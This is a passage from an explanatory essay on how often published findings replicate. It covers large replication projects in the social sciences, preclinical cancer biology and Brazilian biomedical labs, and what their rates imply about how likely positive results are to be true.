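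The organizers asked for a good-faith test of the claim, not necessarily an exact copy of the study. They give the example of a 2009 study of political behaviour in the United States that showed people material about President Obama. A team repeating it years later could use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on why Obama mattered to the claim, which the original paper may not make clear. Every replication therefore involves a theory about which details are important, and that theory can be wrong.

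Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) replicated, with a confidence interval from 49.2% to 60.9%. Giving every paper equal weight lowers the rate to 49.3%, with an interval from 43.8% to 54.7%. Under this weighting, a paper with three claims, two of which replicate, counts as two thirds of a success. The per-paper rate is probably safer to use, because claims from the same paper often share data and methods and so tend to succeed or fail together.

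For 40.4% of papers, the replication failed because it found no significant effect. For another 9.7%, it found a significant effect with the opposite pattern to the original, which is far more than chance should produce.

The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, which fell from about 6% to 1%. Around 80% of papers had a smaller effect in the replication than in the original.

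The rates by discipline are as follows:

| Discipline | Papers | Replicated | Median correlation in originals | Median correlation in replications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 13 | 63.1% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Political science | 15 | 52.0% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Sociology | 18 | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Psychology | 58 | 49.0% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Business | 36 | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 24 | 42.5% | 0.28 | 0.13 |

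Economics had the lowest rate, but differences this large would often arise by chance in samples of this size, so the ranking means little. The same applies to the gap between SCORE's 42.5% and the 61% in the earlier economics project. The projects also covered different kinds of research, since SCORE's category includes finance and research on existing data, while the earlier project repeated only laboratory experiments.

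Replications with new data and with existing data succeeded about equally often (47.8% and 51.4%, respectively). The median correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.11 with new data, but only from 0.13 to 0.10 with existing data. The success rates may be similar because the existing data sets gave some replications rather low power, which offset the benefit of the smaller decline.

SCORE's teams also applied thirteen criteria for success to the same set of replications, although not every criterion suited every paper. The success rate was lowest, at 28.6%, when the original estimate had to lie inside the replication's confidence interval, and highest, at 74.8%, for the pooled analysis. The prediction interval criterion gave 51%, and the small telescopes approach gave 69%. Small telescopes counts a replication as a failure only if its effect is significantly smaller than one the original study would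 have had a 33% chance of detecting. The median of the thirteen rates was 49.3%, the same as the rate for significance in the original direction.

The fact that half of the results replicated doesn't by itself show that something is wrong with the social sciences. *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* argues that nobody can call a rate low without saying what rate would be acceptable, and the SCORE paper acknowledges that the best rate is unknown. Researchers who test unlikely ideas will produce many false leads and an occasional very valuable finding, while a government that bases a policy on a finding needs it to be much more likely to be true. Someone deciding whether to rely on a single result still needs to consider the replication rate, whether or not it is too low.

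### How the choice of studies changes the rate

The main figures from the projects are easier to compare side by side:

| Project | Results repeated | Power of the replications | Replicated | Replication effect as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 97 | 92% for the original effect | 36% | 49% |
| Economics experiments, 2016 | 18 | at least 90% for the original effect | 61% | 59% |
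| *Nature* and *Science*, 2018 | 21 | 90% for half the original effect | 62% | 54% |
| Student projects, 2023 | 176 | not stated, samples often small | 49% | 46% |
| Online experiments, 2024 | 26 | 90% for two thirds of the original effect | 54% | 45% |
| SCORE, 2026 | 164 papers | about 93% for the original effect | 49% | 42% |

The last column compares medians for the student projects and SCORE, and averages for the others.

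A project's replication rate can depend heavily on which subjects it covers. In the 2015 project, 21 of 42 results (50%) in cognitive psychology replicated, but only 14 of 55 (25%) in social psychology did. In the students' replications, the average score was also higher for cognitive psychology (58%) than for social psychology (36%). One likely reason is that cognitive psychologists more often test each participant under every condition. This removes much of the variation between people and gives an experiment more power with the same number of participants.

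SCORE's replication rate depends less on the mix of disciplines. Psychology made up 24% of the original random sample but 35% of the papers with completed replications, because its studies are relatively easy to repeat. Weighting each discipline's rate by its share of the random sample gives an overall rate of 50%, almost the same as the reported 49.3%.

Selection within a discipline is a harder problem, because no such correction is possible for studies that nobody repeated. In the 2015 project, most of the articles that no team chose needed unusual participants, such as macaques or people with autism, or equipment such as brain scanners. Expensive studies may replicate better because researchers take more care over them, or worse because researchers can afford fewer participants. The SCORE paper does not settle which is true.

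The team that repeated the online experiments deliberately chose the results that looked most and least likely to hold up. This probably didn't distort the overall replication rate much, because betting prices implied an average chance of replication of 58.5% for the 26 chosen experiments and 57.6% for all 41. Repeating only the most likely or only the least likely results would have skewed the rate, since 83% of the 12 experiments with the best odds replicated, compared with 33% of the 12 with the worst.

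Which result a team chooses to replicate also matters. The psychology project usually took the last experiment in a paper, while Holzmeister and colleagues picked one result at random when several qualified. Neither team tested every result in a paper, so a failed replication is evidence about one result and doesn't settle whether the paper's other results hold up.

Boyce and colleagues argue that no project has measured the share of all published findings that are truly replicable, and that each project's rate measures something narrower. The 2015 rate, for example, applies to fairly simple experiments from a few well-known journals, repeated in ordinary psychology laboratories. Their argument seems right, and it is a reason to prefer the rate from the project that most resembles the case being judged over an average of all the rates.

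Another limit is that these papers are old, with SCORE's published between 2009 and 2018 and the 2015 project's in 2008. Since then, many journals have begun to require researchers to share their data and code, and the Center for Open Science suggests that reforms over the past decade may have made newer results more repeatable. SCORE found no significant trend by year of publication, but its sample ended before many of the reforms could have had much effect. Papers published in 2026 might replicate more often, but nobody has measured their rate on this scale.

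### What the rates imply about how many results are true

The formula from the previous section turns a replication rate into a PPV, given the average power of the replications. The stated power is 92% for the psychology project and 90% for the economics project. SCORE's best-known figure is a median power of 99.6%, but the formula needs the average, which is lower because a minority of the replications had low power. The average was 97.3% for replications with new data and 86.8% for those with existing data, or about 93% overall.

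All of these figures assume that the original effect sizes were accurate. When results replicate, the effect is typically only 70% to 75% as large as the original, so it is more realistic to use the power to detect three quarters of the reported effect. A replication with 90% power to detect the full effect has only about 68% power to detect the smaller one, and a replication with 92% has about 71%. For SCORE, the median power to detect three quarters of the original effect was 94.5% with new data and 83.7% with existing data. The averages were probably lower than the medians here too, so the table uses 84%.

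| Project | Replicated | Stated power | PPV | Lower power | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 36.1% | 92% | 38% | 71% | 49% |
| Economics experiments, 2016 | 61.1% | 90% | 67% | 68% | 89% |
| SCORE, by paper | 49.3% | 93% | 52% | 84% | 57% |

The encouraging economics figures are uncertain because they come from a sample of only 18. At the stated power, the confidence interval for the replication rate corresponds to PPVs from 38% to 92%. SCORE's 24 economics papers would give a PPV of only 44% if their replications had the same average power as the rest. The available evidence does not show that a positive result in economics is more likely to be true than one in psychology.

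The SCORE estimate is firmer, but more papers had significant results in the opposite direction than its formula predicts. The formula assumes that a false claim has a 2.5% chance of replicating, which implies an equal chance of a significant result in the opposite direction. If about half of the papers' claims were false, only about 1% of papers should have had such a result, but 9.7% did. Some teams may have found real effects that run the other way in a new setting, or the analyses may have understated the uncertainty in the data.

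Whatever the cause, it could also have made some false hypotheses replicate. If misleading results were equally likely in either direction, about 9.7% of papers replicated for the wrong reason and only 39.6% because the hypothesis was true. The PPV then falls to 43% at the stated power and 47% at the lower one. This symmetry assumption is rough, especially for claims about complicated patterns, which have more ways to fail than to succeed. With and without this adjustment, SCORE's results fit a PPV between 43% and 57%, ignoring sampling error.

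## Replication rates in cancer biology

Preclinical cancer research is the laboratory work on cells and animals that comes before trials in patients, such as testing a drug on tumour cells. The first estimates of how often its results hold up came from drug companies, which often repeat published experiments before investing in a project.

In 2011, researchers at Bayer reported on 67 of the company's projects, 47 of them on cancer. They had asked laboratory heads how the published findings behind each project compared with Bayer's own results. The findings matched completely in only 20% to 25% of the projects. In almost two thirds, inconsistencies delayed the project or, more often, ended it. Findings from prestigious journals were no more likely to match Bayer's results than others, nor were findings that several independent groups had published.

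Amgen, another drug company, had an even lower rate. Begley and Ellis (2012), in *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research*, reported that its scientists had tried over a decade to confirm the findings of 53 "landmark" papers and succeeded with six (11%). When a finding failed to replicate, they tried to contact the original authors and exchange materials, and occasionally repeated the experiment in the authors' own laboratory.

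Amgen's 11% is hard to compare with other replication rates. Amgen's scientists deliberately chose papers that described something completely new, and such findings probably had a low chance of being true before any experiment was run. They also tested findings in additional models, meaning other cell lines or animals that stand in for the human disease. Begley (2014), in *The Industry Experience Attempting to Validate Published Data*, listed several kinds of failure, including cases where Amgen could reproduce the specific data but not the general finding. Those cases might have counted as successes in a project that repeated only the published experiment.

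*An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research* (2014) points out that neither company disclosed which effects it tested, how it sampled them, its methods or its data. At Amgen, this was partly because the original authors often demanded a confidentiality agreement before exchanging materials. Outsiders therefore cannot check what the companies counted as a failure. The two reports also may not be independent, since Begley and Ellis note that some papers might be in both.

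### From 193 planned experiments to 50

The 2014 paper announced the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which was meant to provide the open evidence that the companies had not. The Center for Open Science ran it with Science Exchange, an online marketplace for laboratory services. According to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (2021), the team looked for the papers from 2010 to 2012 with the most citations and readers and ended up with 53, all but three from the *Nature*, *Cell* and *Science* families of journals. It then selected 193 experiments that supported the papers' main conclusions.

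The team wrote a detailed plan for each paper's experiments. The journal *eLife* had experts review the plan before the work began, and always invited the original authors to take part. Most of the experiments never reached the end of this process:

| Stage | Experiments remaining |
|---|---|
| Selected from 53 papers | 193 |
| Continued after exchanges with the original authors | 110 |
| Included in plans submitted for review | 97 |
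| Included in accepted plans | 87 |
| Started in a laboratory | 76 |
| Completed, from 23 papers | 50 |

The project lost the most experiments before any laboratory work began. No paper described its experiments fully enough for the team to repeat them without asking for details, such as how many cells the researchers had injected into each mouse. The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they were no help or did not reply. One author, asked for the exact procedure, replied that "a standard procedure was used". For 68% of the experiments, the team obtained none of the original data, which it wanted to use to calculate effect sizes and choose sample sizes.

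Materials were another obstacle. The team asked for cells, antibodies, mice or other key materials for 136 experiments, and the authors were willing to share them for 94. Even then, the paperwork sometimes took so long that the material never arrived. The team waited more than a year for a legal agreement covering one piece of DNA, then made its own. Science News' *A massive 8-year effort finds that much cancer research can’t be replicated* reports that another group refused to share mice it had bred for its experiment, which made a replication impossible. Some authors wanted to help but had lost the hard drives that held their data. As delays raised costs, the team dropped some workable experiments to finish others.

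The team started 76 experiments, and 51 of them needed changes to the approved plan. It managed to make all the necessary changes for only 21 of those. One plan required at least 80% of a batch of tumour cells to carry an added gene. The team tried new cells and the original researchers' suggestions but never reached 80%. It gave up without testing the original claim that killing certain blood-vessel cells makes a brain tumour shrink.

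The team completed 50 of the 193 experiments, or 26%. Science News based its report that only about a quarter "could be reproduced" on this share, which counts every experiment the team managed to repeat, whether or not it gave the original result. Each completed experiment cost about $53,000.

### How many positive effects replicated

The 50 experiments measured 158 effects, because one experiment might record, for example, both tumour size and how long the mice survived. The original authors had interpreted 136 of these effects as positive. The table covers the positive effects for which the original paper gave numerical results, 101 for the first criterion and 97 for the others. The last column combines the effects within each of the 19 papers they came from.

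| Criterion | Effects | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 79% | 89% |
| Significant in the same direction | 43% | 42% |
| Original inside the replication's confidence interval | 18% | 26% |
| Replication inside the original's confidence interval | 43% | 26% |
| Prediction interval | 58% | 32% |
| Combined analysis | 62% | 79% |
| Replication effect at least as large as the original | 3% | 5% |

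Errington and colleagues estimate that if the original results had been accurate, about 87% of the replications should have been significant in the same direction. The observed rate was 43% (95% confidence interval 25% to 62%). The interval is wide for a sample of 97 because many of the effects come from the same papers. Another 7% were significant in the opposite direction, which is more than chance should produce and similar to the 9.7% in SCORE.

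The median standardized difference fell from 2.96 in the originals to 0.43 in the replications, a drop of 85%. Small samples probably explain part of this, since the median sample size in the originals was only eight. With four samples in each group, a difference has to be at least 1.7 standard deviations to be significant, so significant results tend to be overestimates.

The replications were not much larger, with a median of 12 samples, so they could also miss real effects. If the true effect was half the median original effect, or about 1.5 standard deviations, a replication with six samples per group would have only about 64% power. Failures in this project are therefore weaker evidence against an effect than failures in the social science projects, which often had hundreds of participants. But the p-values of the non-significant replications were spread roughly evenly, as in the psychology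 project, which suggests that the effects were absent rather than narrowly missed.

With a replication rate of 43% and power of 87%, the formula used for the social sciences gives a PPV of 48%. The confidence interval around the replication rate corresponds to PPVs from 27% to 70%. If power were 64%, the PPV would be 66%. So the cancer project doesn't show that positive results in this field are less likely to be true than those in psychology, although the effect sizes reported in cancer biology seem much less reliable.

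### Null results

Null results, those originally interpreted as showing no effect, seemed to hold up better than positive ones. Errington and colleagues counted a replication as successful if it passed at least three of five criteria. By this standard, 12 of 15 null results (80%) replicated, compared with 40% of positive results.

Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) showed in *Replication of null results* that this comparison is misleading. Under one of the five criteria, a null result counts as replicated if the second experiment also finds no significant effect, and a small enough experiment will almost always find none, whether or not the effect exists. Pawel and colleagues instead tested whether both experiments in a pair could rule out an effect larger than 0.74 standard deviations in either direction, which is a generous definition of "no effect". Only 4 of the 15 pairs could. Most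 of the others were too imprecise to show whether an effect existed.

This matters to anyone who tests a drug for harm as well as benefit, because two small experiments that find no significant toxicity may both have been unable to detect it.

### Animal experiments

When repeated, 3 of 25 positive effects in animals (12%) were significant in the same direction, compared with 39 of 72 (54%) in experiments without animals, which mostly used cells. Errington and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the original effects. The median effect size was originally 1.61 in the animal experiments and 3.65 in the others, and both medians shrank by a similar proportion in the replications (84% and 78%).

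The same proportional exaggeration of effects causes many more failed replications in animal experiments than in cell experiments, even though the team chose its sample sizes to give at least 80% power for each original effect. A cell experiment with a very large reported effect has more power than this minimum. At the median effect and sample sizes, a simple comparison of two groups would have nearly 100% power in the cell experiments and about 80% in the animal ones. If the true effects were half as large as reported, power would fall to about 70% for cells and 30% for animals.

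Poor methods may also have contributed. None of the 15 original animal experiments reported blinding (keeping the people who measure the results from knowing which animals were treated), and only one reported assigning animals to groups at random. Because almost all of them had the same weaknesses, the project could not test whether better methods would have helped. Research on other diseases also gives some reason to distrust animal experiments. Errington and colleagues cite a programme on spinal cord injury in which only 2 of 12 replications clearly succeeded. They also cite an institute that tested more than 100 potential drugs in a mouse model of the nerve disease ALS and found no benefit, although earlier research had reported benefits.

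Of these rates, the 54% is the closest match for a drug that has killed tumour cells in a dish. A company would often next test the drug in mice, where a positive result looks less likely to repeat.

### A computer's prediction, tested twice

One of the replications tested a computer-generated hypothesis. In 2011, researchers in California compared patterns of gene activity in 100 diseases with measurements for 164 drugs. They predicted from this that the ulcer drug cimetidine would work against a form of lung cancer but not kidney cancer (Dang, 2017, *Mixed outcomes for computational predictions*). They then implanted human tumour cells in mice. After 11 days, untreated lung tumours had grown to about 3.3 times their original volume, and those treated with the highest dose to about 2.3 times.

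Kandela, Aird and Iorns (2017), in *Replication Study*, found almost the same averages, 3.29 and 2.37, using 14 untreated and 13 treated mice. But the untreated tumours varied about twice as much in size as in the original experiment, so the standardized difference was smaller, at 0.93 instead of 1.36. The p-value of 0.035 would normally be significant, but the replication failed by the team's threshold of 0.0167, which they had lowered to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5% across three planned comparisons.

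Both teams also tested doxorubicin, an established cancer drug, to check that their experiment could detect a treatment that works. In the replication, doxorubicin's effect also missed the threshold for statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.0325 from only four treated mice. Because the replication failed to detect the effect of a known cancer drug, it is weak evidence that cimetidine does nothing.

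Cimetidine did pass most of the other criteria. The original and replication estimates were each inside the other's confidence interval, and the combined estimate of 1.04 was significant. It also passed the prediction-interval test, but the original experiment was so small that the interval, from about −0.1 to 2.9, includes zero.

The evidence for the rest of the prediction was also mixed. Cimetidine had no significant effect on kidney tumours in either experiment, as the researchers had predicted. But a direct test of whether it affected lung tumours more than kidney tumours narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). Kandela and colleagues also weighed the tumours, which the original researchers had not done, and found that the drug did not significantly affect their weight.

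Dang thought the original researchers might have focused too much on statistical significance and too little on the size of the effect, a reduction of about 30% that was significant only on the last day. The replication seems to make it somewhat more likely that cimetidine slows these tumours in mice, but it gives little reason to expect a useful cancer drug.

### Objections from original authors and reviewers

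Some scientists objected to the project before it had any results. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told Science News that some were hostile to the idea of independent researchers repeating their work. Others questioned the value of replications and declined to help.

Further objections came once the results were known. One replication tested whether a class of drugs called PARP inhibitors was especially effective against cells from Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer. The team could not get all the original cell lines, so it proposed others from the same disease. The reviewers who judged whether the plan was a fair test raised no concerns. After the replication found no significant effect, reviewers argued that the different cells might explain the result. They also criticized the timing of one experiment, although it was identical to the original. The team discussed these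 possibilities in its report but refused the reviewers' request to label the result "inconclusive".

The reviewers could still be right about the cells, and the project usually repeated each finding only once. In *What have we learned?* (2021), their account of the project, the *eLife* editors Rodgers and Collings stress that a failed replication does not mean the original was wrong. But an explanation proposed after the result needs its own test, because researchers can find some difference between almost any two experiments.

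A more general objection is that the original authors have skills that a written plan cannot convey. If those skills explained most of the failures, replications should have succeeded more often when the authors had shared materials and given good advice. Errington and colleagues found no consistent sign of that. With only 23 papers they could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so their result counts against the objection but does not refute it. Begley also reports that, in Amgen's experience, some original investigators could not reproduce their own data in their own laboratories with their own materials, which is further evidence against the objection.

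### Preclinical research as a diagnostic test

*Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, by Patrick Kane and Jonathan Kimmelman, compares preclinical research to a diagnostic test for treatment ideas. A highly cited paper is like a positive test result, because it encourages other researchers and companies to develop the idea, perhaps as far as a clinical trial.

Kane and Kimmelman estimated the PPV of this test from the *eLife* editors' summaries of the 17 published replication reports. Five reports reproduced important parts of the original paper, six had mixed results, four reproduced none of what they tested and two could not be interpreted. They counted half of the mixed reports as successes, which gave 8 out of 17, or 47%. Leaving out the two uninterpretable reports would raise this to 53%.

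They also calculated a much lower rate, 16% (8 of the 50 papers in the original plan), by counting every unfinished replication as a failure, much as analysts of clinical trials keep patients who drop out in the count. They reasoned that laboratories that doubted their results or had poor records may have been less willing to cooperate. But one of the paper's peer reviewers objected that many replications had stopped only because of the budget. The 16% is correct only if every untested paper would have failed, so it is a lower bound and probably far too low as an estimate.

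Kane and Kimmelman then asked how much evidence a positive preclinical paper provides. If 10% of the hypotheses that enter preclinical research are true, a PPV of 47% implies a likelihood ratio of 8, half that of an experiment with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. If 30% are true, the ratio is only 2, because more of the successes would have been true anyway. With the PPV of 16% and a prior of 10%, the ratio is 1.7. Nobody has measured the prior, so these figures mainly show how much the likelihood ratio depends on it.

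The same reviewer thought the comparison with a diagnostic test was too simple. Many of the papers investigate how tumours work rather than test a treatment, and one such finding might lead to several treatments or none. Kane and Kimmelman accepted that their model leaves out a lot, but argued that the sponsors of even the most basic studies probably hoped to prevent or treat cancer.

Their most useful point is that laboratory experiments, like diagnostic tests, can miss real effects. Clinical trials can catch a false positive, but this places a heavy burden on patients who volunteer to take a drug that turns out to be useless. Trials cannot correct a false negative, because a treatment that laboratories wrongly reject is never tested in patients. The cancer project provides almost no information about how often this happens, because it chose papers with positive claims, and its few null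 results came from those same papers.

Efforts to prevent false positives can make such misses more common. For example, lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 would require larger experiments. Animals, tissue samples and skilled researchers are limited, so laboratories could test fewer hypotheses. Kane and Kimmelman expect missed treatments to do the most harm in areas such as childhood cancers, where few competing laboratories would correct the mistake. Expert judgement cannot easily replace the experiments, since preclinical researchers in one study could not predict which replications would succeed.

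Kane and Kimmelman knew of no attempt to measure how often a field wrongly rejects true hypotheses. They suggested asking laboratories to repeat the early experiments behind treatments that later proved effective, without telling the laboratories which experiments these are. The share of repeats that failed would give some idea of how often a laboratory would have abandoned a treatment that works.

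## What happens when common laboratory assays are repeated in other laboratories

The cancer project repeated experiments from prominent papers, usually once each, so it could not show how ordinary papers fare or how well two replicating laboratories would agree. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative took experiments from a broad sample of Brazilian biomedical papers and assigned each one to three laboratories. *The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative* (Amaral, Neves and colleagues, 2019) gave 2021 as the expected date for results, but the Covid-19 pandemic closed many of the laboratories for long periods. The fullest account is *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2026), which corrects a preprint from 2025.

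The project tested single comparisons between two groups, and each comparison used one of three standard methods. The first, the MTT assay, estimates how many cells in a sample are alive. Researchers add a yellow chemical that living cells turn purple, then measure how much light the sample absorbs. A laboratory could use the assay to test whether a drug kills tumour cells.

RT-PCR measures how active a gene is. Active genes produce RNA, which the method converts into DNA and then copies until there is enough to measure. The elevated plus maze tests anxiety in rats and mice. It is a raised, cross-shaped platform with walls along two of its four arms. Anxious animals tend to stay between the walls, so a drug that reduces anxiety should make them spend more time in the open arms.

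### How the project chose and repeated the experiments

The coordinators searched for papers from 1998 to 2017 with at least half of their authors in Brazil. A paper qualified if its title or abstract mentioned a statistically significant result from one of the three methods and the experiment used only commercially available materials. From each paper they took the first significant comparison between two groups. They dropped experiments that would cost more than about $1,300 to repeat, then kept the first 20 for each method that they could assign to three laboratories.

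This sample is closer to everyday biology than the cancer project's, but it still favours cheap and simple experiments. In a reply to reviewers that *eLife* published with the paper, the coordinators reported excluding 75% of the RT-PCR experiments, 37% of the MTT experiments and 21% of the maze experiments because too few laboratories had the expertise or equipment.

One of the reviewers objected that a single comparison taken from a paper does little to settle whether the paper's conclusions are right. The coordinators agreed, and replied that they had wanted to measure how often experiments replicate rather than to correct the record in any one field. A rate per experiment is arguably more useful than a rate per paper to someone who has only a single confirmation.

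The coordinators copied each paper's description of its methods into a draft protocol and left blanks where details were missing. Each laboratory filled in the blanks separately, without seeing the original paper or its result, and other project members reviewed the protocol. This gave three slightly different protocols for each experiment, as the coordinators explained in an interview, eLife's *Reproducibility*. They wanted to know how often a laboratory could repeat a finding from the published article alone, so they did not use advice from the original authors. They chose sample sizes to give each replication 95% power to detect the original standardized difference.

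Once a laboratory had finished, three members of a validation committee read a report on how the experiment was done, but not its results. If any of them had serious doubts, the committee discussed whether to count the experiment as a valid replication. Fifty-six laboratories carried out 143 of the 180 planned replications. The committee rejected 53 of those, leaving 90 replications of 45 experiments.

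### How many results replicated

The project used five criteria, and combined the valid replications of each experiment before applying the first three:

| Criterion | Experiments that passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The original estimate is inside a prediction interval based on the replications | 17 of 39 | 44% |
| The combined replication estimate is inside the original's confidence interval | 13 of 45 | 29% |
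| The combined replications are significant in the original's direction | 9 of 45 | 20% |
| At least half of the replications are significant in the original's direction | 10 of 45 | 22% |
| At least half of the replicating laboratories judged the result a success | 19 of 45 | 42% |

The 20% is about half the cancer project's rate. The coordinators report that 39% of the effects repeated in that project were statistically significant in the same direction as the original, and the figure was 43% among effects with numerical results. The 20% is based on only 45 experiments, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 34%.

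The two highest rates come from the least demanding criteria. One is the prediction interval, which gets wider when the replicating laboratories disagree with each other, so an original result can pass because the replications were inconsistent. The other is the laboratories' own judgment, and many laboratories counted any effect in the right direction as a success.

The coordinators recalculated the replication rates with different combinations of criteria, sets of experiments and statistical methods to see how much these choices mattered. The results ranged from 0% to 78%, with a median of 25%, and half of them were between 19% and 33%. An analyst's choices can change the rate greatly when the sample is small, but most reasonable choices give a rate well below half.

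The effects shrank about as much as in the cancer project. The higher group's average was 80% above the lower group's in the median original experiment, while the median difference in the replications was 8%. The combined replication effect was smaller than the original in 41 of the 45 experiments (91%). Two of the 11 significant combined results were in the opposite direction to the original.

The three methods differed in how much the effects shrank and in how consistent the measurements were:

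| Method | Factor by which the effect shrank | Variability in originals, relative to replications | Replications that departed from the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTT | 1.51 | 85% | 88% |
| RT-PCR | 1.75 | 28% | 98% |
| Elevated plus maze | 2.01 | 74% | 100% |

The first two columns of figures are medians. Suppose a paper reported that one group's average was twice the other's. If the effect shrank by the typical amount for its method, the ratio in replications would be about 1.3 for MTT and 1.1 for RT-PCR, and there would be no difference between the groups for the maze. A positive MTT result therefore seems to deserve more trust than one from the maze, which fits the cancer project's finding that cell experiments replicated more often than animal ones.

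### Why the replications had less power than planned

The variability column in the table compares coefficients of variation, which measure the scatter among samples as the standard deviation divided by the average. Across all three methods, the median original experiment had 55% as much scatter as its replications.

The coordinators had chosen the sample sizes using the scatter that the original papers reported. The replications were noisier, so their power to detect the original difference between the averages fell below the target. Lower power reduces the number of significant replications and widens the prediction intervals, which lowers the 20% and raises the 44%.

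In 35 of the experiments, the combined replications still had at least 80% power to detect the original difference. Of these, 26% were significant in the same direction as the original, and the prediction-interval rate fell to 38%. Low power therefore explains some of the failures, but probably not most of them.

Low statistical power explains more of the non-significant replications for RT-PCR than for the other methods. The RT-PCR replications were so much noisier than the originals that some could easily have missed a real effect. In the MTT and maze experiments, power was usually adequate and the non-significant effects were closer to zero, so the original results that failed to replicate are more likely to be false positives, or to hold only under the original laboratory's conditions.

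The original RT-PCR papers may have reported too little scatter. Selecting significant results favours experiments whose samples happened to vary little, but that seems unlikely to explain a more than threefold difference. The coordinators suspect that some papers' error bars showed the variation among repeated measurements of the same sample, which agree better than measurements of separate samples. Other papers may have labelled standard errors as standard deviations. If so, the original experiments provided weaker evidence than their p-values implied.

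For the 35 experiments with adequate power, the formula from the earlier sections gives a PPV of 27% if the average power was 90%, or 49% if the true effects were so much smaller than reported that power was only 50%. Most of this range is below the estimates for cancer biology and the social sciences, but 35 experiments are too few to establish a difference. The formula also attributes every failure to a false hypothesis or to chance, but errors by the replicating laboratories may have caused some of them.

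### Mistakes by the replicating laboratories

The committee rejected 53 of the completed replications, or 37%. In 18 of these, the laboratory departed too far from the protocol, and in 12 it counted the wrong thing as an independent sample. Another nine had too few samples, six had inadequate records, two gave uninterpretable results, and six had several of these problems. The laboratories accepted 77% of the rejections.

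Smaller departures from the protocol occurred in 95% of replications. Most happened because cells or animals behaved unexpectedly, or because of problems with facilities and suppliers. Mistakes and deliberate changes by the laboratory were less common.

The replicating laboratories were at institutions similar to those behind the original papers, used protocols that other scientists had reviewed, and knew that the coordinators would check their records. The original experiments presumably had similar problems, and no committee screened them before publication. A single confirmation from an ordinary academic laboratory should therefore be discounted somewhat for experimental mistakes, as well as for bad luck and biased reporting.

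The rejected replications succeeded about as often as the accepted ones, so including them barely changes the replication rate. The coordinators suggest that different flaws had opposite effects. Straying from the protocol can hide a real effect, while using samples that are too alike can make a chance difference look significant. The flaws may therefore have changed individual results even though the overall success rates were similar.

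The coordinators also made mistakes, and after publishing the preprint they found errors in the data for 26 replications, 18% of the total. They had sent every laboratory a summary of its results to check, but errors such as wrong sample sizes and swapped group labels remained, so they now think some laboratories did not check carefully. The corrections reduced the valid replications from 97 to 90 and the experiments from 47 to 45. The range across the five criteria moved from 15–45% to 20–44%, so the errors hardly affected the overall result, although they could reverse the result for a particular experiment.

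The team also made a mistake when copying out a protocol for an MTT experiment, changing a concentration from millimolar to micromolar, a thousandfold reduction. Two of the three laboratories corrected the error, but the third did not, and the committee excluded its replication. If the third laboratory had been the only one to repeat the experiment, and nobody had checked its work, a negative result would have looked like evidence against the original finding.

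### How far the replicating laboratories disagreed with each other

The coordinators compared how much an original result differed from a replication with how much two replications of the same experiment differed from each other. These gaps should be about equal if the original experiments were no different from the replications, but the gap involving the original was typically 1.21 times as large. So if two replications differed by a factor of 1.5, the original would differ from a replication by a factor of about 1.8.

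The excess suggests that something about published results, such as selective reporting, exaggerates them. Some excess would appear even without bias, because the project chose only significant original results, which tend to be overestimates. But the disagreement among the replications probably came from differences in the laboratories' conditions, protocols and execution, because the laboratories did not know the original result and had no obvious reason to prefer one answer.

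For the maze, the laboratories' results differed from the original 1.55 times as much as they differed from each other, which is clear evidence that the originals differed by more than the usual variation between laboratories. For RT-PCR the ratio was 1.36, but chance could explain the excess. For MTT it was only 1.12, so the laboratories disagreed with each other nearly as much as they did with the original.

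The comparison is less precise than the coordinators had hoped. Only nine experiments had three valid replications, while 27 had two and nine had one. The coordinators told *eLife* that they would now assign each experiment to five or six laboratories, even if this meant repeating fewer experiments. They had expected to find the problems that psychologists emphasize, such as flexible analysis and publication bias, and came to think that the technical difficulty of laboratory work was also important.

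### The same cells and drugs in five laboratories

The laboratories in Brazil could have disagreed partly because they used separate protocols and supplies. Niepel, Hafner and colleagues (2019) largely removed those differences in *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays*. Five American research centres tested how eight drugs, mostly cancer drugs, affected one line of non-cancerous breast cells. One centre sent the others identical batches of cells, drugs and ingredients for the growth medium, along with a detailed protocol.

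For each drug, the centres estimated the dose that roughly halves cell growth. Their first estimates differed by up to 200-fold. A difference that large could change whether a drug appears to work at a dose patients can tolerate.

One centre then spent time tracking down the causes. The researchers had expected genetic differences between batches of cells to be important, but cells from several sources varied less in one laboratory than identical cells did across the five centres. The main causes were in the measurements:

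- One centre had not counted cells under a microscope as the protocol required. It used a common commercial test that measures ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. For two of the drugs, the two methods gave very different estimates of the maximum effect (0.61 and 0.57 apart on a scale from −1 to 1). For another drug they differed by only 0.03.
- Another centre's image software counted some dead cells as living and counted cells with several nuclei more than once.
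- The response to some drugs changed over time. With one of them, the measured effect ranged from almost none to a complete halt in growth within 50 hours, so small differences in timing could matter a great deal.

A substitution can be harmless for one drug and badly misleading for another, so a laboratory that checks its method on a few familiar drugs may wrongly conclude that it works for all of them. The ATP test can also err in the same way each time if a drug changes how much ATP cells contain without killing them.

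Two years later, an experienced scientist at the lead centre and a new colleague who had never run such an assay repeated the measurements with new batches of plates, medium and serum. Their results were indistinguishable from the earlier ones. The newcomer's dose estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.17. When all five centres repeated their measurements, the estimates were typically off by a factor of about 1.4, and 90% were off by no more than a factor of 2.5.

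This is encouraging, since it shows that laboratories can agree closely on a standard assay. But it took a sustained joint effort by specialists, and even then results varied more between centres than within the lead centre. Repeated results can also differ within a single laboratory. *Large inherent variability in data derived from highly standardised cell culture experiments* describes wide variation between repeats of the same drug tests in one long-running screening programme.

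### Repeats inside one laboratory and independent repeats

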